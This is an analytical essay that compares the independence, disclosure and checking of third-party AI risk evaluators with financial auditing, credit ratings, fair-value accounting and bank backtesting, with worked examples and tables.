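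Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories still under the old system, without warning their auditors. At these factories, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just below it, presumably because an implausibly low reading would have looked suspicious. A regulator with risk estimates from many AI developers could look for similar bunching just below the developers' thresholds.

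Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from recruiting more honest auditors. The old safeguards, including compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, had done little to stop false reports while factories chose and paid their auditors.

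About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, as one would expect when the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. The regulator used the accurate reports it received, but AI evaluators can't yet count on anyone using theirs.

### What the trial cannot separate

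Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat visits mattered most. The researchers think the parts depended on one another. Even with repeat visits, an auditor who wanted the factory to hire it again would still have had a reason to be lenient. Random assignment without a fixed fee might have left the auditor without enough money to do the work, and without checks, the auditor could easily have kept a higher fee without doing better work. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped in its own right, but the evidence for that did not come from a randomised comparison.

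The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain why auditors became more honest. It was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but an auditor who had been inventing measurements had to spend about 26,000 more to take real ones. On average, such an auditor would have earned slightly less by becoming honest, so the checks or the loss of the factory as a customer must have mattered too.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. One difference is that pollution auditors measure something that someone else can measure again ten days later. In AI, a second evaluator could repeat a test of whether a model can write working exploits. But she couldn't check in the same way whether the first evaluator had invented a judgment that the overall risk is "low". The trial is therefore better evidence about auditors who distort facts than about those who make generous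 forecasts.

### Bond ratings when the issuers pay

Credit ratings, like AI risk reports, are forecasts. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it. Agencies once sold these grades to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had the most to gain by pleasing the issuer or the most room to be generous.

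Nobody randomised this change, and a higher rating is not necessarily wrong. Companies paying for a rating may also have told the agency more about their finances, though that wouldn't easily explain why the rise was confined to those bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite later supporting evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

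The rating agencies' experience suggests that payment can affect a forecast even when nobody invents data. We can't use it to estimate how much a particular evaluator would yield to pressure, especially one that takes no fee.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. American companies still pay for their own audits, but under the Act a committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. Enron's executives had been able to get Carl Bass, Andersen's technical expert, taken off their account. Managers who wanted a stubborn auditor replaced would now have to persuade the directors first.

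The Act's ban on consulting for audit clients covers valuations, so an audit firm can't value a client's 20-year gas contract and then certify its own figure. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over to colleagues after five years, although the company may keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Company executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts.

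Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms as well as audit partners, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat's old system did require a change of firm, with poor results, so this was probably not the Act's most important omission. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

The Act's closest equivalent to the repeat visits in Gujarat is inspection by the PCAOB, the public board that supervises audit firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the files behind a selection of audits, so a firm has to be able to defend its work to someone who isn't its client.

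Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, among foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, because countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but it fits the trial's result that auditors take more care when somebody may check their work.

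The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has legal powers over auditors, but Congress could still abolish it. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to do so and give its duties to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate. The SEC already appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

### Who picks and pays AI evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment of the company's research, as Bot Mutiny reported. Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units used to measure model use, and METR spent most of them on analysing data. METR says on its website that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This is a much weaker tie than Andersen's $52 million a year, though losing the tokens would presumably make METR's work harder or more expensive.

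Access probably matters more to METR than tokens do. Developers decide which evaluators to let in, and METR can't assess their unreleased models without their cooperation. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A Gujarati auditor who reported too much pollution faced a similar problem, and the trial solved it by taking the choice of auditor away from the factory, which no AI developer has agreed to.

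METR's staff are also close to the people they assess. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who didn't have the conflict reviewed that person's work. Sarbanes-Oxley is stricter about the most senior jobs. It bars an audit firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

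Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify many METR staff, because the rules treat an auditor who has lived with or dated someone at the client as conflicted. The essay also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

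The argument about friendships is weaker than it seems, because METR went on to question Anthropic's public conclusion about its research threshold. A strict rule against such friendships might also exclude many of the few people who understand the subject. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't send them home. Even that authority doesn't always help, since government examiners worked inside JPMorgan throughout the London Whale affair.

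Other evaluators may have more conventional conflicts of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year. If $25 million of that went to Accenture, it would equal the fee Andersen earned for auditing Enron in 2000. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers.

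Anthropic concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", but its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's new team meets the condition on share ownership more easily than the one on operational independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies.

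### Vetoes, redactions and delays

The terms on which evaluators publish have changed quickly. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that it had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, OpenAI had agreed that its four embedded assessors could publish independently, although it could still redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

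| Review or agreement | What the evaluator sees | Power to block publication | Redactions and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's written answers | OpenAI had to approve the text | Covered by the approval |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic held a veto | Anthropic could redact any part but redacted nothing |
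| METR on Anthropic's research pace, November 2026 | Interviews and extensive internal data | METR disclosed no veto | Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the key evidence |
| Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team, October 2026 | Access close to an employee's | None | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

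A veto distorts what the public learns even if the reviewers are honest. Suppose developers commission ten reviews, four are critical, and the developers block three of those four. The public then sees seven reviews, only one of them critical. Reviewers may also soften a draft so the developer will let it through.

There is no sign that this happened in October. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of its misalignment argument, but said that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Their changes after Anthropic's comments were minor. They had started the review before Anthropic announced its new terms, and they expected different terms to govern later work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the embedded METR staff can publish without an Anthropic veto.

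Anthropic could have blocked the October review, yet it was published in full, while METR's November assessment appeared without most of its best evidence. The difference in access probably explains this. The October reviewers had read one document, much of which Anthropic had already published, whereas METR's November assessment drew on internal measurements that competitors would want to see. As evaluators get deeper access, their judgments should improve, but readers may be able to check less of the reasoning.

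Heavy redaction can be avoided, though. In its pilot assessment of four developers early in the year, METR reported that, except where noted, no redacted material was important to its conclusions. Evaluators can also assess a company's own redactions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted original and judging the public version's redactions against four criteria.

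The most useful protection in the November terms was METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something important. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers know roughly what is missing, but not which conclusion it supports. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

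Companies can also limit a review by narrowing its scope. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no unwelcome finding to suppress, but outsiders still have no independent figure for the split. METR disclosed the change, as a financial auditor would have had to, but nothing obliged Anthropic to reinstate the check.

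When models come out quickly, delaying a review can be as effective as vetoing it. OpenAI released Astra so soon after its first public warning that a month's delay could have held back a critical review until customers were already using the model. A listed American company can't file its annual accounts without the auditor's opinion, but an AI developer can release a model while its evaluator is still waiting for permission to publish.

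### Anthropic's reasons for secrecy

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason is partly commercial, but it also has some weight as a safety argument. If the missing pages explained how to train better models with less computing power, publishing them could help less careful developers catch up, which would put more pressure on Anthropic to hurry.

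However, the same reason could justify removing nearly all the evidence about this threshold. To judge whether research has sped up, a reader needs to know what the company has discovered and how fast, which is also what a rival would most like to know. Enron could similarly have argued that its forecasts of gas prices were trade secrets. Redacting instructions for making a pathogen is easier to defend, because a reader can usually follow the conclusion about risk without them.

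On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

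In a letter of the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee that had to scrutinise the risks. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns about developers putting competition ahead of public safety.

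Byrne's distinction seems right. The danger Anthropic describes comes from other developers reading the evidence, and a committee bound to secrecy isn't a developer. Politicians do leak, and few could interpret an estimate of algorithmic progress, so a specialist public body might be a better reader. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the security of its models. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers, and that power might extend to this kind of evidence.

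Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence secret, and shareholders see only an opinion of a few pages. They can put some trust in it because the board's inspectors may later read the auditor's files and punish the audit firm if the work was poor. No such inspector reviews METR's files. Anthropic could let a public inspector see everything METR saw and still keep its secrets from competitors.

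### Which protections AI evaluators have

Two Anthropic executives approve each risk report. The closest parallel in Sarbanes-Oxley is probably the rule that executives must certify the accounts. Executives who approve a report can't easily claim later that they knew nothing about it. But if the report is misleading, they don't face the criminal penalties that the Act created for false accounts.

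The ban on consulting has a partial equivalent in AI: Anthropic publishes criteria for independence, and METR takes no fee. Both practices are voluntary, and the White House accord does not define "independent".

The accord has no equivalent of the rule that independent directors hire the auditor. It has a board committee oversee the findings, but the company brings in the evaluator. This would be fairly easy to change. Anthropic could let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are outsiders, choose the evaluator and decide disputes about redactions. The trustees would still be part of Anthropic's governance, much as an audit committee is part of the company it oversees.

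Frontier AI has no equivalent of compulsory auditor rotation either, and for now that may be for the best. Few organisations can assess a leading developer, and a new team would need months to learn what the old one knew. Given how little rotation achieved in Gujarat, a developer would gain more by admitting a second evaluator than by replacing the first.

A second evaluator could also supply the repeat checks. OpenAI has admitted four assessors and could let one of them choose a fifth of another's tests at random and rerun them without warning. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about working as an evaluator. But all four of OpenAI's assessors depend on OpenAI for access, so none has much reason to embarrass another by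 finding it too lenient. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated the readings would never audit those factories themselves and had nothing to lose by contradicting the first auditor.

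## Whether disclosure rules correct biased estimates

Disclosure rules can also let a company make its own estimate but require it to publish its method, so that readers who distrust the figure can adjust it. American accounting rules have treated modelled values this way since 2008, and researchers have measured how much readers adjust them. The new laws on AI developers rely on much the same idea.

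### Three levels of inputs

In September 2006, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, issued *Fair Value Measurements*. The standard, known as FAS 157 and now section ASC 820 of the board's rulebook, defines fair value as the price a company would receive for an asset in an orderly sale on the date of the accounts. If there is no such sale to observe, the company must estimate the price using the assumptions that buyers would make.

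The standard sorts the inputs to a valuation into three levels:

- Level 1 inputs are quoted prices for the identical asset in an active market.
- Level 2 inputs are other market evidence, such as the price of a similar asset or a published interest rate.
- Level 3 inputs are unobservable, so the company supplies its own assumptions.

The least observable input that significantly affects a valuation determines its level. The 20-year gas contract belongs in Level 3 because of its assumed gas cost, no matter how carefully the staff do the rest of the valuation.

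The standard also removed a restriction introduced after Enron's collapse. Guidance issued in 2002 had largely stopped companies from recording a profit on the day they signed an energy-trading or derivative contract unless market data supported it. After FASB withdrew that guidance in 2006, a company could again report a modelled gain at signing if it followed the new rules and disclosed the effect of its Level 3 values on earnings.

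### What a Level 3 disclosure contains

The current rules, reproduced in Deloitte's *Fair Value Disclosures Requirements*, make a listed company publish four main things about each class of Level 3 assets:

1. the valuation method, with any change of method and the reason for it;
2. the significant unobservable inputs, with their range and weighted average;
3. a reconciliation of the opening value with the closing value, showing gains and losses, purchases, sales, settlements, and assets moved into or out of Level 3;
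4. a description of how different inputs could have changed the result.

Suppose the gas company starts a year with its contract valued at $19.6 million. During the year it earns the expected $2 million margin, and at year-end staff lower the assumed cost of gas from $2.80 to $2.75 a unit.

| Movement in value | $ million |
|---|---|
| Opening value | 19.6 |
| Gain as the remaining payments draw nearer | 1.6 |
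| Gain from the lower assumed cost | 4.8 |
| Margin received in cash | −2.0 |
| Closing value | 24.0 |

The company reports a gain of $6.4 million, three-quarters of which comes from a five-cent change in an assumption. The rules don't require it to split the gain this way, but a reader could see the total, the cash received and the new input, and work out roughly what happened. Enron's shareholders had only a statement that the values reflected "management's best estimate".

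A determined company can still hide a lot. It reports inputs for a whole class of assets, so one very optimistic contract may go unnoticed among 200 cautious ones. It must describe how a different input would affect the value, but it doesn't have to calculate the effect. Private companies are exempt from publishing the range of inputs and the description of uncertainty.

### How much investors discount Level 3 values

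If investors fully believed a bank's valuations, each extra dollar of reported assets should add about a dollar to the value of its shares. *FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms* (Song, Thomas and Yi, 2010) tested this on American banks in the first three quarters of 2008. *Market pricing of banks’ fair value assets reported under SFAS 157* (Goh, Li and colleagues, 2015) tracked the same relationship until 2011.

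| Value investors gave each reported dollar | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three quarters of 2008, Song and colleagues | $0.97 | $0.97 | $0.68 |
| 2008, Goh and colleagues | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.79 |
| 2009, Goh and colleagues | $1.07 | $0.96 | $0.85 |
| 2010, Goh and colleagues | $1.04 | $1.00 | $0.88 |
| 2011, Goh and colleagues | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.88 |

Investors noticed the labels. By 2011 the gap between Level 3 and the other levels was no longer statistically significant. Goh and colleagues attribute this to calmer markets, but FASB had also expanded the disclosures in 2010 and 2011, so better information may have helped.

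A discount doesn't show that the banks inflated their figures. Investors may have marked Level 3 assets down because the estimates were noisy, or because a bank in trouble would struggle to sell them. Goh and colleagues favour these explanations because investors did not value Level 3 assets less at banks that had reported large Level 3 gains. They also found no larger Level 3 discount at banks with little capital. That is less reassuring, because those banks tended to understate their risk, and investors may have missed the understatement.

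An average discount also fails to correct individual estimates. Suppose two banks each report $100 million of Level 3 assets, but one bank's assets are worth $100 million and the other's only $74 million. Investors who can't tell the banks apart will value each bank's assets at $87 million, which is the correct average but $13 million off for each bank. Because investors discount accurate reports too, the honest bank now has a reason to exaggerate.

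Investors therefore need a way to tell which companies to believe. Song and colleagues found that investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets at 82 cents at well-governed banks and 6 cents at poorly governed ones, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 6-cent estimate comes from three financial quarters during a banking crisis and is probably too low to take literally, but the difference is large. More detail also seems to help. Goh reports in *Fair Value Disclosures Beyond SFAS 157* that companies reduced investors' uncertainty about their Level 3 assets when they voluntarily explained more than the standard required.

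The discount protects people deciding what to pay for a share, but it doesn't correct a bonus or a capital requirement calculated from the reported figure. The public can't apply a similar discount to an AI developer's "low" risk rating, because there is nothing for them to buy at a lower price.

### Mortgage assets in 2007 and 2008

The new standard came into force as the market for American mortgage securities was collapsing. House prices had fallen, borrowers were defaulting, and few investors would buy complicated securities backed by their loans, so banks turned to models to value them. Laux and Leuz (2009), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, calculate that large bank holding companies used quoted prices for 34% of their fair-value assets in early 2007 and 19% two years later. Citigroup moved $53 billion of assets into Level 3 between the third quarter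 of 2007 and the first quarter of 2008.

Many bankers blamed the accounting for making the crisis worse. They argued that a bank that had to write its assets down to panic prices would run short of capital and sell assets to raise cash. Those sales would push prices lower and force other banks to write down their own assets.

Laux and Leuz think fair-value accounting could worsen a crisis in principle but wasn't a major cause of the financial crisis. Loans made up about half or more of bank holding companies' assets, and mostly stayed in the accounts at their original cost. At the 31 that failed between January 2007 and July 2009, loans were about three-quarters of assets and trading securities hardly mattered. The rules also let banks disregard prices from forced sales and use models when markets became inactive. Lenders to Lehman Brothers or Bear Stearns would have worried about mortgage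 losses under any accounting method.

If anything, banks seem to have reported values that were too high. The investment bank Merrill Lynch sold $30.6 billion of mortgage-backed securities for 22 cents on the dollar, at a loss of $4.4 billion, so it had been valuing them on its books at about 36 cents, 65% more than the buyer paid. At the four largest bank holding companies, even the lowest outside estimate of future loan losses was 45% to 76% higher than the losses implied by each company's own figures.

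Laux and Leuz acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect fear of forced sales, and that fair values may have done little damage partly because banks used them for so few of their assets. Their case against the bankers' explanation is still persuasive, because market prices are hard to blame for excessive write-downs when banks valued most of the troubled securities with models.

Disclosure let outsiders see that Citigroup had moved $53 billion of assets into Level 3, the least reliable category, but not what those assets were worth. In April 2009, under pressure from Congress and the banks, FASB made it easier to move assets into Level 3. A public standard can also change at a convenient moment, although in this case everyone could see the change and who had asked for it.

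### Private loans in 2026

Investment funds now make many loans that banks used to make, and these loans rarely trade. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026) puts the worldwide market at about $3.5 trillion. In September, SEC staff reminded funds to compare their models regularly with any available market evidence.

An adviser that values the loans it manages may earn higher fees by valuing them higher. In June two shareholders sued Blue Owl's technology-lending adviser, alleging that it had inflated values to collect $276 million in fees (Romero, 2026, *Investors sue Blue Owl advisor, allege inflated marks drove windfall fees*). A class action reported in November concerns Blue Owl Technology Finance, a listed fund in the same group that lends mainly to software companies. Investors accuse the fund of overstating its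 loans in merger documents by ignoring rising interest rates and the threat that AI poses to its borrowers (Romero, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses Blue Owl of inflating assets in $4.3B merger*). The fund's shares have fallen by more than 40% since listing, though a share price can fall for many reasons.

The SEC's settled case against another adviser, Madison Capital, shows that a regulator can punish a poor estimate without waiting for a loss. When the pandemic hit in March 2020, Madison kept using its usual price, face value less certain fees, to sell loans to funds it managed. BDO's *SEC Enforcement* explains that the offence was failing to reassess that price as the market changed. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Charges Adviser Over Principal Trade Practices in Season and Sell Program* reports that all but one of the 143 loans performed or were repaid in full, but Madison still paid a $900,000 penalty. It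 had already reimbursed the funds about $5 million, plus interest, according to McDermott's *SEC action acts as valuation processes reminder for credit funds*.

The same approach would suit AI risk reports. A regulator could act on a careless assessment even if the developer released the model and nothing terrible happened, and would not have to prove that the risk was high.

### What AI developers must disclose

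California, New York and the European Union have each written disclosure rules for the largest developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When duties apply | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | EU duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group | Developers of models with systemic risk that sign the code |
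| What they disclose | A public safety framework and a public report with each new frontier model; summaries of internal risks go to the state | A public framework and similar reports; safety incidents go to the state within 72 hours | A framework and a report on each model, sent to the AI Office; public summaries where needed |
| Outside evaluation | Not required, but the developer must describe any it used | Not required | Required, with exceptions for comparatively safe models and for failing to find a qualified evaluator |
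| Maximum penalty for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. As of December 2026, its duties take effect in a few weeks. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. The EU penalty in the table is for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information.

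California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable at the time. Careful developers need some such protection because honest estimates are often wrong. But this exception would also make it hard for a prosecutor to challenge a developer for choosing a favourable method from several defensible ones.

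The largest gap in California's law is that developers write their own standards, and the law doesn't say how precise the thresholds in them must be. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development.

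These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague document would score badly even if its staff were careful. But a vague document also makes a fine unlikely. A developer that promises to "consider" a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would violate a framework.

A developer may also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. The argument has some merit, since a company that could be fined for missing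 ambitious targets might stop setting them. But the state may not be able to enforce the stronger policy.

The EU code is more demanding about the thresholds themselves. METR quotes a clause requiring risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Google DeepMind's public threshold for AI research has no number, so it seems to fall short, though the version the company gives the AI Office may be more exact. Developers send much of what the code requires only to that office, so Europeans may benefit from a better check that they cannot see.

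In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, however, and Congress would have to pass a law to replace SB 53 or the RAISE Act outright. In October 2026 Congress was still arguing over drafts. One leaked draft, written by Anthropic, would have overridden much of state law. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because of the state rules it would have removed.

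### Filing to sell shares

By late October Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company gives the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Misleading statements in an S-1 can cost far more than a California fine. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the S-1 contained a material false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

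Damages depend on how far the shares fall. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and a misleading statement cost buyers a fifth of that, the company could owe about $10 billion, or 10,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The law also covers opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose a developer writes in its S-1 that AI has sped up its research by less than a factor of two, but omits that its own central estimate is 1.97. A court might well find the statement misleading if the difference mattered to investors. The law protects listed companies' forecasts when they come with suitable warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. This legal risk may be one reason Anthropic declared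 in an amended S-1 that its research threshold had been met.

Companies often respond to the threat of liability by warning about every risk they can think of. A filing that lists 80 dangers leaves disappointed investors little to sue over, but it makes it hard for other readers to tell which dangers the company takes seriously. Mowshowitz, partway through reading Anthropic's S-1, remarked that it "repeats a lot". The accountants who audit a filing's financial statements don't vouch for what it says about catastrophic risk.

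Securities law also protects investors, whose interests can differ sharply from everyone else's. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can add $10 billion to its value by releasing a model, but the release has a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $2 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders come out ahead because they gain $10 billion and face an expected loss of $5 billion, while the public faces an expected loss of $20 billion. Even if the company disclosed all of this accurately, its investors would still want the release. They might sue if it had concealed plans for a costly pause.

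### A disclosure for a capability threshold

A developer could report on a capability threshold in much the same form as a Level 3 asset. The entries below are for an invented company whose threshold is research progress at twice the pace it would expect without AI's help.

| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Verdict and estimate | Not met; 1.8 times the pace expected without AI |
| Range | 1.3 to 2.4 |
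| Methods tried | Five, giving 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4; the company reports the median, as it decided before seeing the results |
| Main unobservable input | The share of the recent speed-up caused by AI: 80%, with staff estimates from 60% to 95% |
| What would change the verdict | A share above 92%, or an overall pace 2.7 times the old one instead of 2.2 |
| Change since the last report | From 1.5 to 1.8: new test results added 0.4, and lowering AI's assumed share from 85% to 80% took off 0.1 |
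| Evidence that has weakened | Models reached the maximum score on two of six tests, and staff judgment has replaced them |
| Changes to the threshold | None; after any change, the company also gives the verdict under the old wording |

Overall progress is 2.2 times its old pace, an increase of 1.2. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the company would have reached 1.24 times the old pace without it. Dividing 2.2 by 1.24 gives the estimate of about 1.8. A reader who thinks AI caused 95% of the increase can redo the calculation and get about 2.1, which is over the threshold.

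The row on changes would have required JPMorgan's trading office to report that a new model, rather than smaller positions, had halved its VaR in 2012. The row on weakened evidence serves the same purpose as the rule that made Citigroup report its transfers into Level 3. It would show when a developer had switched from relying on a test to relying on opinions. The last row would have required Anthropic to say whether its models met the old wording of its biological weapons threshold.

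Secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing these figures than to publishing the underlying evidence. METR has already published a similar range for Anthropic's pace of research, and the figures don't reveal how to train a better model. For thresholds without a natural number, such as help with biological weapons, the company could publish the spread of its experts' estimates of a novice's chance of success with and without the model. Those figures would be rougher, but readers would learn more from them than from a rating of "low".

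A developer could still try ten methods and list the five it liked. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could check whether any were left out, a factual question that is much easier to settle than whether 1.8 is right. A regulator could also reduce the incentive to report a low central estimate by tying precautions to the range. If extra safeguards were required once the estimates from any two of five agreed methods exceeded 2, this company would have to start them now.

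## Whether AI risk estimates can be checked as asset values can

Even if a developer fills in every row of that disclosure honestly, readers may not know whether 1.8 was right. If nobody can ever find out, the comparison with accounting may be misleading.

### The case against the comparison

An asset's estimated value can eventually be checked against what the asset pays out or sells for. Enron's forecast for the Blockbuster video service had visibly failed within months. An AI risk estimate is harder to check. If a developer rates a risk "low" and no catastrophe happens that year, the developer may have been right or merely lucky.

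AI risk estimates differ from asset values in other ways. An auditor can add the value of a gas contract to that of a power plant because both are in dollars, but help with a pathogen and a doubling in the pace of research have no common unit. Enron's managers gained from high values, whereas an AI developer may want to look safe to regulators and powerful to customers. Enron used partnerships to hide debts, while somebody who misjudges a new technology may have made an honest mistake. Shareholders can sue over false accounts, but most of the people whom an AI model might harm own no shares in its developer.

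Even if all of this is right, accounting offers AI policy more than a few cautionary tales. But the point about catastrophes is serious, as some arithmetic shows.

### The Basel backtest

A bank's trading model gets a verdict every day. An accurate 1-in-100 value-at-risk (VaR) model should produce about 2.5 exceptions, or days with larger losses than it forecast, in 250 trading days. Luck will push the number up or down. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

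C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. Adding these up gives an accurate model a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions and a 0.03% chance of ten or more.

Each quarter, supervisors count the exceptions from the past twelve months and place the bank in the green or yellow zone described earlier, or in a third, red zone. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) bases the zone boundaries on these chances and sets how much the capital multiplier rises for each number of exceptions.

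| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Chance of at least this many from an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | Nothing | 100% |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 | 10.8% |
| Yellow | 6 | 0.50 | 4.1% |
| Yellow | 7 | 0.65 | 1.4% |
| Yellow | 8 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| Yellow | 9 | 0.85 | 0.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | 0.03% |

The bank in the earlier example, with a daily VaR of $10 million, needs about $95 million of capital in the green zone. Five exceptions would raise that to about $108 million, and ten to about $126 million. The Committee sized the increases to correct for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days, and if trading results follow a bell curve, a VaR that covers 99% is about 1.14 times as large. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly offsets that shortfall.

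In the yellow zone, a bank must show that its model is sound to avoid the penalty. In the red zone, supervisors are supposed to raise the multiplier automatically and start looking for the fault.

The test often misses inaccurate models. If a model's VaR is so low that losses exceed it on 2% of days, the model still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee acknowledged this weakness but preferred an imperfect rule to one based purely on judgment.

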